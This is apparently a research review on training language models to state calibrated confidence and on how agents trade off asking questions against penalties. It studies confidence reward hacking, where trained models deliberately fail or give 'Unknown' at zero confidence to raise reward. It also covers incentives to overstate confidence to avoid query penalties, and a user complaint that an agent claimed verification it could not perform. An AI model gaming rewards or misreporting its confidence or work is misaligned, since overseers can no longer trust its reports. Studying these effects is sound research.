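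The same repair doesn't work for every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic rule gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. With 1 point added for correctness, an honest model that is right half the time averages 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is again worse than failing on purpose. When a model states a confidence near 0 and is right, the Brier term subtracts almost 1, and the correctness point offsets the loss. The logarithmic rule has no lower limit there, so no fixed bonus for correctness can always offset the loss. The proof by Damani and colleagues therefore needs a bounded score.

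Under RLCR, every difference in confidence also affects the reward, which was not the case in Gao's argument. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build such rewards from the error penalties of Kalai and colleagues. If one draws a threshold t at random and counts the answer only when the model's stated confidence exceeds t, a right answer that counts earns 1 and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t). When t has probability density 2(1 − t), which makes low thresholds more likely than high ones, the average reward is exactly the RLCR reward. Stating a confidence of 0.6 instead of 0.1 therefore changes the result at every threshold between the two.

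Damani and colleagues used RLCR to train a model on 20,000 questions from a version of HotpotQA in which they had removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. They tested it on this version of HotpotQA and on six other tests it had not been trained on, which covered trivia, science, math and common sense.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other tests | ECE on other tests |
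|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error and lost about one point of accuracy. The classifier in the third row is a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers are right. It did nearly as well as RLCR, which means that much of the improvement is possible without changing how the first model is trained, but running two large models takes a lot of compute. On the unfamiliar tests, RLCR's ECE was less than half of RLVR's, but it was still 0.21, which is a large error for a system that uses stated confidence to decide whom to trust.

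In a second experiment on math, ECE was 0.10 after RLCR, compared with 0.26 after RLVR. A variant that first learned from 500 written examples of reasoning about uncertainty was even better calibrated, but its accuracy outside math fell significantly. The researchers suspect that the extra step made the model forget some of what it knew.

### The cost in accuracy

According to Ma and colleagues, RLCR improves calibration but worsens reasoning. On AIME 2024, a hard math competition for high-school students, their model was right 40.0% of the time after RLVR and 32.8% after RLCR. On LiveCodeBench v5, a set of programming problems, accuracy was 32.0% after RLVR and 26.7% after RLCR.

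Ma and colleagues attribute the loss to a conflict between training for accuracy and training for calibration. A model's responses to the same question differ in confidence, and the confident ones are more often right. Training for accuracy makes these responses more likely, which raises average confidence. If the model is already overconfident, training for calibration has to lower average confidence. It can do so by lowering the stated numbers, but it also tends to make the confident responses less likely, so the model loses some right answers. Ma and colleagues prove that under these conditions the updates for the two goals point in partly opposite directions.

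This doesn't contradict the theorem of Damani and colleagues, which describes the best policy but not how easily training reaches it. The proof of a conflict also assumes an overconfident model, so it no longer applies once the model is calibrated.

To avoid the conflict, Ma and colleagues use one reward for correctness, which adjusts only the reasoning and answer, and a separate reward that adjusts only the confidence the model writes afterwards. Their method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), reached 41.6% on AIME 2024. Across all five math tests, its accuracy was 60.8% and its ECE was 0.128. Without the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE doubled to 0.258, which is good evidence that the separation helps.

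The evidence that RLCR harms accuracy is weaker. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the drop there is about two problems, averaged over repeated attempts. Across the five math tests, RLCR was 56.5% accurate and the RLVR model was 57.4% accurate when it also had to state its confidence. RLCR was more accurate on three of the five. The RLVR model reached 60.4% when the researchers read its confidence from token probabilities. Most of the gap between 60.4% and RLCR's 56.5% therefore appears when the RLVR model has to state its confidence, without any change in the reward. RLCR was less accurate than RLVR on all three programming tests, by 1.3 to 5.3 points.

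DCPO lacks RLCR's guarantee of honesty. Its confidence reward is minus the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. The target is a weighted average of whether this answer was right (1 or 0) and the share of the model's sampled answers to the question that were right. If the share is 0.6 and the weights are equal, the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. A model that can't tell whether its answer is right loses 0.24 on average by stating 0.6 but only 0.20 by stating 0.8, so it does better by overstating its confidence. Tan and colleagues point out that the reward isn't a proper scoring rule. It still produced good calibration in the experiments, perhaps because the share of right answers is less noisy than a single outcome.

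### Failing on purpose

A model that deliberately gives wrong answers to make its low confidence accurate is doing what Tan and colleagues call confidence reward hacking. Damani and colleagues had described the incentive, and Tan and colleagues set out to see whether models act on it. They describe a reward scheme by two functions, f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. A scheme is non-hackable if it meets these conditions:

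- Higher confidence raises the reward for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one.
- For any probability of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states that probability.
- The expected reward of an honest model rises with its probability of being right.

Plain right-or-wrong grading meets a weak form of the definition that allows ties. It never rewards a deliberate error, but it gives the same reward whatever confidence the model states. RLCR meets the strict form. If a scheme satisfies the first two conditions, the third only requires that a right answer earn at least as much as a wrong one when stated confidence is close to 0. If the Brier term is multiplied by k, a right answer stated with confidence 0 earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so the scheme is safe only if k is at most 1. With k = 2, an honest model with probability p of being right has an expected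 reward of p(2p − 1). This is negative when p is below one half, so failing on purpose earns more on all such questions.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on a version of HotpotQA with two source paragraphs removed at random. A question is harder if the missing paragraphs were relevant. The table shows accuracy after training with different rewards.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
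| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier term (k = 1, as in RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier term (k = 2) | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic term | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier term only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With k = 2, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. Some of its responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The logarithmic term did more damage, as the theory predicts, because it makes failure the better choice whenever p is below about 0.65.

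The incentive to fail doesn't determine how much accuracy a model loses. On BigMath, a set of math problems, the k = 2 reward left accuracy almost unchanged, even on hard problems, where the model was right only about a third of the time and would have received more reward by failing. On DeepMath, another math set, the same reward drove accuracy to nearly zero at every level of difficulty. One non-hackable scheme reduced accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%, although it gave the model no reason to fail.

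"Unknown" with a confidence of 0 is also arguably not a bad response when the paragraph containing the answer is missing. Many users would prefer it to a guess that is right one time in five. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should say with full confidence that there isn't enough information, or guess and state a very low confidence. But the model also gave up on questions it could have answered, and a confidence of 0 didn't show which ones.

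Even non-hackable schemes can push a model toward overconfidence or underconfidence when training stops short of the ideal. Tan and colleagues arrange them on a spectrum by how much expected reward a model loses when it misstates its confidence. With the Brier term at k = 1, a model loses 0.04 whether it overstates or understates by 0.2. The scheme at the underconfident end gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. If p is 0.6, a model under this scheme loses 0.077 by stating 0.8 and 0.038 by stating 0.4. Other schemes penalize overstatement less than understatement, and they approach right-or-wrong grading, which doesn't penalize misstatements at all.

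In theory, an honest report is best under all of these schemes, but models trained with schemes nearer the overconfident end of the spectrum generally stated more confidence relative to their accuracy. This pattern held for three small models, except in one experiment where many responses had an invalid format. A developer who thinks overconfidence is the more dangerous error could therefore choose a scheme that penalizes it more heavily, without giving the model an incentive to misreport its confidence.

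### A score with no further consequence

In all of these experiments, stated confidence affected only the model's reward. Stating a low confidence such as 0.2 did not get the model help with the question, and stating a high one such as 0.95 did not lead to an action that could harm anyone. This makes honesty easy to obtain, because the model can't use the number for anything else.

If low stated confidence triggers a query, however, an agent penalized for querying can gain by overstating its confidence. Under RLCR, an agent that states 0.75 when its actual confidence is 0.6 loses only 0.0225 in expected reward, and even a small net penalty for the query could outweigh that loss.

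## Agents trained with a charge for each question

In three recent experiments, researchers trained language-model agents that could question a simulated user, with rewards that depended on the questions they asked. The agents chose when to ask, and a question could get them information they needed, unlike a hedge or an "I don't know". None of the rewards depended on stated confidence, so any change in that confidence would have been a side effect of training, as it is under RLVR.

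### Penalizing questions that take effort to answer

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Seed-OSS-36B on tasks with vague instructions. To make the instructions vague, they had a language model shorten detailed requests, which cut the software tasks from an average of 194 words to 11. Another model, GPT-5-Nano, played the user and could see the original request. In the main task, the agent had to find the functions in a codebase that needed changing.

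The reward combined a score for the task, a score for the questions and a score for respecting the user's preferences, such as wanting short questions. The score for the questions had three parts:

- The agent gained 0.05 if all its questions were easy, meaning that the original request contained the answers.
- It lost 0.1 for each question that made the user think and then reply "I don't know".
- It lost 0.5 for each question that would have required extra work, such as reading code.

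The agent therefore lost no points for asking easy questions, except with a simulated user who disliked all questions. With this user, who appeared in one of every thirteen training prompts, the agent lost 1 point if it asked anything. The training formula also raised negative totals to zero, so an agent that earned no points for the task lost none by asking bad questions.

In a preliminary experiment, Sun and colleagues varied the score for the questions.

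| Score for questions | Questions | Good questions | Bad questions | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.65 | 2.39 | 2.26 | 51% |
| Penalties | 0.806 | 0.722 | 0.084 | 90% |
| Penalties and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.08 | 93% |

With penalties alone, the agent dropped almost all of its bad questions but also 70% of its good ones, so the share of good questions rose from 51% to 90%. Adding the bonus brought some good questions back, but the agent still asked 57% fewer of them than when its questions were not scored.

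The share of questions that are good shows how well the agent used the user's time, while the number of good questions better indicates how much it learned. If a task requires three facts, an agent that gets all three by asking six questions has a share of only 50%. An agent that asks one good question has a share of 100% but still lacks two facts. However, a question seems to count as good whenever the user could answer it easily, so some of the good questions the agent stopped asking may have been unnecessary.

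Unlike the preliminary experiment, the main experiment included task scores. The table gives the F1 score for finding functions and the percentage of right answers for web research. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of functions the agent named that were correct and the share of correct functions that it named.

| Reward | Finding functions | Web research |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 18.2 |
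| Task only | 56.8 | 25.5 |
| Task and questions | 55.5 | 26.6 |
| Task and preferences | 53.4 | 23.0 |
| Task, questions and preferences | 56.3 | 26.6 |

When the reward already covered preferences, adding the score for questions raised the results by 2.9 and 3.6 points. Sun and colleagues explain that agents without this score ask many poor questions instead of addressing what is blocking them. When the reward covered only the task, adding the score lowered one result by 1.3 points and raised the other by 1.2. The web research test had only 100 tasks, so differences this small could be due to chance. Penalizing questions did not clearly reduce task success, which suggests that the agent did not need most of the questions it stopped asking.

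Even with the penalty, the agent asked more questions after training than before. Its average rose from 0.5 to 1.2 questions per session, and it went from asking in 50% of the vague software tasks to asking in all of them. It asked less only when compared with an agent trained without the penalty. Comparing a single agent before and after training would therefore mix the effect of the penalty with that of the rest of the training.

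Sun and colleagues also had 33 people with programming experience work with the agents. The trained agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, and people found the number of questions about right in 79%. But it asked more high-effort questions than the original model, even though the reward penalized these most heavily. The simulated user's judgments of effort evidently didn't match real people's very well.

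The researchers didn't measure confidence before or after training. The closest evidence is the participants' comments, which include complaints that the trained agent claimed to have verified its work when it couldn't run the tests, but the original model drew a similar complaint. The results therefore don't show whether the drop from 4.65 questions to 0.806 came from greater competence, a lower asking threshold, an inflated internal estimate or overstated confidence.

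### Hidden gaps in the instructions

Judging whether an agent asks enough is easier when the number of missing facts is known. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, had annotators put three to five "blockers" into each of 300 tasks. A blocker is a piece of missing, ambiguous or contradictory information that prevents a correct solution. Half the tasks involve software and half involve writing database queries in SQL. In one SQL task, for example, the agent has to find the number of "quick pit stops", but the task doesn't define "quick".

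An agent usually discovers a blocker only after starting work. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers in the SQL tasks when it could explore the databases, but 11% when it could only read the tasks. A language model plays the human. It supplies the missing information if the agent's question targets a blocker and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models passed at most 5% of the time without asking questions, and that at least one model passed close to 90% of the time when it had all the information. An agent therefore can't make up for a missing answer by being better at programming.

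They score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1. Precision is the share of questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers the agent resolves. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If an agent asks 50 questions and resolves four of five blockers, its precision is 8%, its recall is 80% and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An agent that asks one question on the same task and resolves one blocker has 100% precision, but its Ask-F1 is 33% because its recall is 20%. An agent that never asks has an Ask-F1 of zero.

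The next table shows how often three models solved a task in at least one of three attempts.

| Model and tasks | Solved with all information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, SQL | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQL | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4, SQL | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
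| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

GPT-5.5 had the highest overall Ask-F1 of the ten models tested, at 53%, and solved 27% of the SQL tasks and 32% of the software tasks.

Success falls so steeply because the agent has to resolve every blocker. If it has an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers, it resolves all four in 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it has a 36% chance of doing so at least once, which is close to Claude's result on SQL. A 70% drop in good questions, as in the experiment by Sun and colleagues, would make success very rare here.

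Asking well doesn't guarantee success, though. On Scale AI's leaderboard for its own benchmark, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have almost the same success rate, about 20%, even though Gemini's Ask-F1 was 43% and GLM's was 30%.

Trinh and colleagues describe the GPT models as confidently acting on wrong beliefs, and Claude as noticing its uncertainty without resolving it. They base this on a language model's classification of failed attempts. The classifier examined 20 cases in which Claude, working on SQL with the option to ask, had pursued the wrong goal or made something up. In eight of them, Claude had submitted an answer despite clear evidence that it was wrong. Though the sample is small, this looks more like a low confidence threshold for asking than an inflated estimate of its chance of being right. The GPT models' failure to ask fits either explanation.

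Instructions can change how much an agent asks. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, a new question tool and told it that it would fail if it didn't ask. It asked 4.7 questions per attempt, up from 0.5, and its success rate rose from 7% to 53%. The model had received no further training, so it must already have been able to ask useful questions. Under similar instructions, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked only 0.9 more questions per attempt and reached a 12% success rate.

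### A gate against never asking

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B to ask better questions. The model gained 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it received a reward from 0 to 1, equal to the share of blockers it had resolved. They set this final reward to zero unless the model had resolved at least one blocker, to stop it from scoring without asking any questions.

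The gate is redundant as written, because a model that resolves no blockers has a share of zero anyway. Never asking is unattractive because it earns nothing, while a good question earns a lot. In a task with four blockers, each one resolved is worth 0.3 plus a quarter of the final reward, or 0.55 in total. If a question has probability h of targeting a new blocker, its expected reward is

0.55h − 0.1(1 − h),

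which is positive when h is above about 15%. With the penalty alone, every irrelevant question would cost 0.1 and a good one would earn nothing, so the model would do best by staying silent.

Solving the task earns no reward in this scheme, so the model doesn't learn to make the comparison that the asking rule requires, between the drawback of asking a question and the harm of making an error. The 15% figure depends only on the rewards that the researchers chose for questions and blockers.

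Even so, the trained model solved more tasks. *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that on SQL, the model's Ask-F1 rose from 18% to 46% and its success rate from 11% to 24%. On software, Ask-F1 rose from 4% to 21% and the success rate from 1% to 7%. Each domain had only 30 test tasks, so the gain in software success amounts to about two tasks.

A model trained only on SQL also asked better questions on software tasks, and training on software helped with SQL, though both gains were smaller than those from training on the same kind of task. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve on its own. But every task in the benchmark has at least three blockers, so a general habit of asking more specific questions would also carry over. They could distinguish these explanations by testing whether the trained model still asks questions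 when nothing is missing.

The researchers didn't measure the model's confidence before or after training, and they didn't train a version without the 0.1 penalty for comparison. Recall rose, so there is no fall in useful questions to explain. If a larger penalty did make the model ask fewer useful questions, the design would rule out that it had learned to do without the answers. But it couldn't show whether the model had become more willing to guess, had become surer that it was right, or had only started stating higher confidence.

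### Paying for what an answer reveals

A user can answer a question easily without telling the agent anything useful. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) therefore reward each question by how much the reply helps a model predict the correct answer, a method they call CIGAsk. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on PACIFIC, a set of questions about companies' financial tables and reports, with GPT-4o playing the user. About 16% of the questions are ambiguous, for example because they ask for an amount without saying which year.

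A frozen model, whose weights stay the same throughout training, scores each reply. Let P₁ be the probability it gives the correct answer when the conversation includes the reply, and P₀ the probability when the reply is deleted. The question's information gain is

ln(P₁/P₀).

This gain is limited to between −0.5 and 2, and the agent receives 0.3 times the result. If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is ln 3, or about 1.10, and the agent receives 0.33. A reply that leaves the probability unchanged adds nothing to the agent's reward, and a misleading one can reduce it by up to 0.15.

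The frozen model gives a question and its reply the same value throughout training. If the model in training did the scoring, that value would change with the model's predictions. For example, a model already nearly certain of the correct answer without the reply would give the reply almost no credit. Training might also favor a model that predicts poorly without the reply, because the gain is larger when P₀ is lower. Li and colleagues make the general point that the reward would drift. A related method, covered in the next section, trains a model against its own frozen confidence.

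An agent that never asks during training can't learn to ask from the information gain. Li and colleagues therefore add a separate reward based on labels that mark which questions are ambiguous. The agent gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question and loses 0.3 for not asking. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear question and gets 0 for answering one directly.

This reward discourages the agent from never asking, because it penalizes the agent for not asking when the question is ambiguous. If the agent thinks a question has probability a of being ambiguous, it expects 0.6a − 0.3 from this reward by asking and −0.3a by not asking. Asking is better when a is above one third. Replacing 0.3 with another value doesn't change this threshold, only how much the reward matters compared with the information gain and the score for the final answer.

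The next table shows the results when Li and colleagues removed or changed parts of the reward. The answer score is again an F1, this time based on the words the agent's answer shares with the correct one.

| Reward | Answer score | Score after asking | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CIGAsk | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Information gain scored by the model in training | 0.607 | 0.359 | 23.3% | 9.8% |
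| No information gain | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| No ambiguity reward | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

Letting the model being trained score its own questions was worse than leaving out the information gain. With a frozen scorer, the information gain mainly improved the answers, while the ambiguity reward had a much larger effect on how often the agent asked questions.

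When the ambiguity reward was removed, the share and number of good questions again moved in opposite directions. Assuming 16% of the test questions are ambiguous, 39% of those the full CIGAsk agent asked about were ambiguous. Without the reward, this share rose to 47.5%, but the agent asked about 80% fewer ambiguous questions.

Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise. When Li and colleagues set the ambiguity reward to 0.1 or 0.5 instead of 0.3, the answer score was about 0.70, below the 0.736 they got with no ambiguity reward. That is hard to explain except by chance. The drop in how often the agent asked questions, from 87.3% to 17.1%, is much larger than the variation between these runs.

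The quality of the replies also affected how much the agent asked. When Qwen2.5-3B played the user instead of GPT-4o, the agent queried the user on 46.2% of the ambiguous questions. The researchers checked eight of the small model's replies, and only one matched the user's intended meaning. Under the asking rule, an agent should ask less when the human is less reliable, so a test must keep reply quality constant to isolate the effect of a query penalty.

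Li and colleagues didn't measure the agent's confidence before and after training. The frozen model's probabilities can't replace that measurement, because the frozen model doesn't change and its probabilities concern an answer the agent doesn't know. When the researchers turned off asking on two sets of general-knowledge questions, the trained model scored 56.2 and 25.9, and the original scored 54.0 and 25.1. These scores suggest that the model's general knowledge changed little, but they don't show how well either model would do on the financial questions without asking. The lower rate of asking without the ambiguity reward may reflect a lower threshold, but without confidence measurements we can't attribute it to any one of the four causes.

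### The missing measurement

Researchers could measure confidence in all three settings by saving unfinished sessions and giving the same ones to the original model, a version trained without the query penalty and a version trained with it. Sharing sessions gives each version the same information. Training also changes how an agent explores a task, so versions that start from the beginning may end up with different information.

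At each saved point, the researchers would ask the model how likely it is to finish correctly with no further replies. They would also measure its internal estimate, for example with a probe fitted before the penalty training. Then they would have the model finish once without the option to ask, to get its success rate, and once with that option, to see whether it asks.

HiL-Bench would suit this comparison because the right confidence is known in advance to be very low. An agent that can't ask questions should succeed at most about 5% of the time if no blocker has been resolved. Suppose both versions succeed 5% of the time, but the one trained without the penalty states 10% confidence and the one trained with it states 60%. The penalty would then have made the model overstate its chances, and the probe could help show whether its internal estimate had risen too.

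Experiments should also vary the size of the penalty. Under the reward used by Trinh and colleagues, in a task with four blockers, a question needs a 15% chance of success to be worth asking when the penalty for an irrelevant question is 0.1. Raising the penalty to 0.5 would raise that threshold to 48%. If stated confidence rose with the penalty while the success rate without asking stayed the same, that would be much stronger evidence than a fall in the number of questions.

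## Language models offered an expert at a stated cost

The agents in the previous section learned the penalty for asking a question from their rewards in training. A developer can also state the penalty in the prompt, which takes no training. If agents weighed that penalty correctly, raising it would make them ask less without changing their confidence.

You et al. tested seven open-weight models: five of Alibaba's Qwen models, Google's Gemma-4-E4B and Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B. Each model was given 2,291 four-option exam questions and could either answer each one itself or consult an expert. A correct answer earned 1 point, whether it came from the model or the expert, and a wrong answer earned 0. Consulting the expert subtracted a fixed fee and a waiting cost, even if the expert was wrong. The prompt stated all these values. The researchers combined three levels of expert accuracy (60%,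 80% and 95%), three fees (0 to 0.2 points) and six waiting costs (0 to 1.5 points), which gave 54 conditions.

They measured confidence with a separate prompt that asked only for an answer and mentioned no expert. They took the probability of the most likely option, corrected it with temperature scaling, and used the same value for that question in all 54 conditions. The separate prompt matters because an offer of help can distort the measurement. When Kumaran and colleagues put a confidence threshold for seeking advice into the prompt, the option probabilities mostly reflected whether the model had decided to answer.

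### Asking at a guaranteed loss

Under the asking rule, a model should consult the expert when its confidence is below the expert's accuracy minus the costs. The table compares this rule with what the seven models did.

| Offer | Asking under the rule | Asking by the models |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting cost rises from 0 to 0.1 | Falls by 10.1 to 15.6 points | From a fall of 0.6 to a rise of 14.4 points |
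| Expert accuracy rises from 60% to 95%, no costs | Rises by 42.0 to 72.4 points | From a fall of 4.3 to a rise of 5.6 points |
| Waiting cost of 0.8 | 0% | 20.3% to 96.2% |
| Waiting cost of 1.5 | 0% | 20.8% to 94.1% |

With a waiting penalty of 1.5 points, a right answer from the expert earns the model at most −0.5 points, less than it gets for answering wrongly itself. Asking is therefore a mistake at any level of confidence, however accurately the researchers measured that confidence. The first small penalty raised the rate of asking by at least 12 percentage points in four of the seven models. Six of the seven asked more often at the highest penalty than with no penalty.

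A preference for right answers over points doesn't explain these models' behavior well, though it may be reasonable and would often justify consulting an expert who is 95% accurate. A model with that preference would ask far more often when the expert's accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, but these models hardly changed how often they asked. It would also have no reason to ask more because of a fee.

The researchers switched off the models' reasoning and read each decision from the probabilities of the first response token, so the models had no chance to work out the scores. They also checked 46 models from nine developers, with varying response formats. The rate of asking at the highest cost, where asking meant a loss, was clearly above 5% in 28 of these models and clearly above 50% in 16.

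Lower confidence still predicted more asking in all seven models. With no waiting cost, they asked the expert about 38.3% to 97.9% of the questions in their least confident tenth and 0% to 52.0% of those in their most confident tenth. The cost mostly increased asking at every level of confidence instead of limiting it to the doubtful questions. At a waiting cost of 0.1, Qwen3-32B asked about 83.9% of the questions it was most confident about, while under the rule no model would have asked about more than 4.9% of such questions.

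### Why a price can raise asking

Part of the rise seems to come from the mere mention of waiting. When no points were at stake, telling the models that the expert would reply after 0 seconds made five of the seven ask more often, by up to 23 percentage points. A sentence about the expert may draw attention to the option of asking. You et al. also copied internal activations from a prompt with a cost into the same prompt without one. In two of the three models tested this way, the copied activations pushed the decision in the same direction as the cost itself.

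Weak arithmetic explains some of the errors. In a test without exam questions, the models nearly always identified the larger of two numbers. When they had to calculate from stated accuracies and costs which action had the higher expected score, they chose correctly only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time (guessing would give 50%). When the prompt included both expected scores, they chose correctly 83.4% to 99.7% of the time.

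Doing the arithmetic for the models didn't solve the problem on real questions, though. When the prompt gave the expected score for consulting, all seven models still asked the expert more often with the first small penalty than with none. On a set of science questions, a table with both expected scores also lowered three models' accuracy, by 5.6 to 35.6 percentage points in one setting. Unrelated text of the same length did much less harm.

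Models respond better to a confidence threshold than to a stated cost. Kumaran and colleagues told models to answer if they were more than T% confident and otherwise to seek an oracle's advice. As T rose from 0 to 100, GPT-4o sought advice more often, and its confidence on each question still helped predict whether it would. But it was too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it was equally likely to answer or seek advice at a T of 46, rather than 80. The same instruction had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B until the researchers rephrased it.

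A model told the penalty for consulting an expert must first work out how confident it needs to be to answer alone, and then apply that threshold. These experiments suggest that models are worse at working out the threshold than at applying it, although the experiments differed in their models and prompts.

### Separating the threshold from the self-estimate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju separated a model's threshold for asking from its estimate of its own accuracy by telling it how accurate a prediction was likely to be. They used records of real human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest kept a hotel booking. The model predicted the decision, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate the case to a human.

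In the first condition, each case came with a finding from a simple statistical model, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had their loans approved. The researchers plotted the language model's escalation rate against this stated accuracy and fitted a straight line. The accuracy at which the line crossed 50% escalation was the language model's implicit threshold. In the second condition, they left out the finding, so the language model had to judge its own accuracy. They then found the stated accuracy that would have produced the same escalation rate and took it as the language model's estimate of its own accuracy.

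Suppose a model escalates 70% of cases when the stated accuracy is 60%, and 30% of cases when it is 90%. A line through these two points crosses 50% escalation at a stated accuracy of 75%, which is the model's threshold. If the model escalates 40% of cases when no accuracy is stated, the same line puts its estimate of its own accuracy at 82.5%. If it is actually right 75% of the time, it is overconfident by 7.5 percentage points.

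Across eight models, the thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini and 56% for Qwen3.5-9B to 91% for GPT-5-nano and more than 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% means that the fitted line stayed above 50% even for a prediction that was certain to be right. The prompts in these conditions gave no costs, so no threshold was correct, but the models' default behavior varied widely. The larger model had the higher threshold in the Qwen family but the lower one among OpenAI's models, so size did not consistently predict the threshold.

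The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Overconfidence wasn't associated with a low threshold for acting. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest average self-estimate, 97%, but also one of the highest thresholds. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but only because large errors cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points in one condition and overestimated it by 27 in another.

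The method assumes that the added sentence about accuracy changes only what the model believes about its chances. If the sentence also makes the model more willing to escalate, as the 0-second wait did, the self-estimate will be wrong. Several curves also rose and fell, so the same escalation rate could correspond to more than one accuracy. Because the researchers inferred the self-estimate from behavior, it may also differ from the confidence a model would state if asked.

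Even so, the method could help identify what a query penalty changes. A researcher could measure the curve before and after training. If the model escalated less at every stated accuracy, its threshold would have fallen. If the curve did not change but the model escalated less when it wasn't shown the finding, its estimate of its own accuracy would have risen.

### Stating the stakes

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also told two models that a wrong action cost four times as much as escalating, so a model should act only when its chance of being right is above 75%. The table shows how often each model made the better choice between acting and escalating. Every prompt included the accuracy finding.

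| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen until it could also reason at length. This suggests that the models tested by You and colleagues might have made fewer mistakes with reasoning switched on. But those models had to estimate their own chances of being right, while Qwen's prompt included the accuracy figure, which makes the calculation much easier.

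Reasoning helps less when the model isn't given an estimate of its chance of being right. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) let Qwen3-8B answer factual questions directly or look up a document first, at a stated cost. Without reasoning, the model looked up a document for nearly every question. With reasoning, it no longer did so, but its choices depended only weakly on the cost. They became much more sensitive to cost when the prompt included a corrected estimate of the model's chance of being right.

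The robot models in Pathak and Krishna's study also ignored the price of a question. Given their low accuracy on dropped objects, the two models examined in detail should have asked at prices below about 5.3 and acted alone at higher prices. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL, asked every time at prices from 1 to 10. The other, Cosmos-Reason2, asked in up to 89% of cases when the prompt stated the costs. It asked in as few as 11% when the prompt instead told it to ask only if its chance of being right was below the correct threshold. It stated 100% confidence in every diagnosis of a dropped object, so the rule did not call for a question in those cases.

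None of these experiments tested whether telling a model the penalty for consulting an expert changes the confidence it reports. The closest evidence is from *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. A right answer earned 1 point and abstaining earned 0, so at a penalty of 100 a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. The models kept answering almost every question, and their stated confidence barely changed.

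The penalty changed neither the models' stated confidence nor their decisions, so the experiment can't show how an incentive that did change decisions would affect stated confidence.

A price in the prompt therefore doesn't reliably reduce asking in models that haven't been trained to respond to it. A query penalty in training works differently, because it changes the model's parameters whether or not the model can interpret the price. Such a penalty could change how often a model asks, or the confidence it states, even if a price in the prompt changes neither.

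### Training a model to respond to the price

You and colleagues trained three of their models with a method they call confidence-anchored payoff training (CAPT). It minimizes the loss

L = −average[q × A + (1 − q) × z₀] + β(KL₁ + KL₂) + λ(M₁ + M₂).

- q is a smooth stand-in for the decision, close to 1 if the model strongly favors consulting and close to 0 if it strongly favors answering.
- A is the expected score from consulting, which is the expert's stated accuracy minus the costs.
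- z₀ is the confidence of the original model, measured before training and then frozen.
- KL₁ and KL₂ measure how far the probabilities of the four answers have moved from those of the original model. KL₁ applies to prompts that offer an expert and KL₂ to prompts that only ask for an answer.
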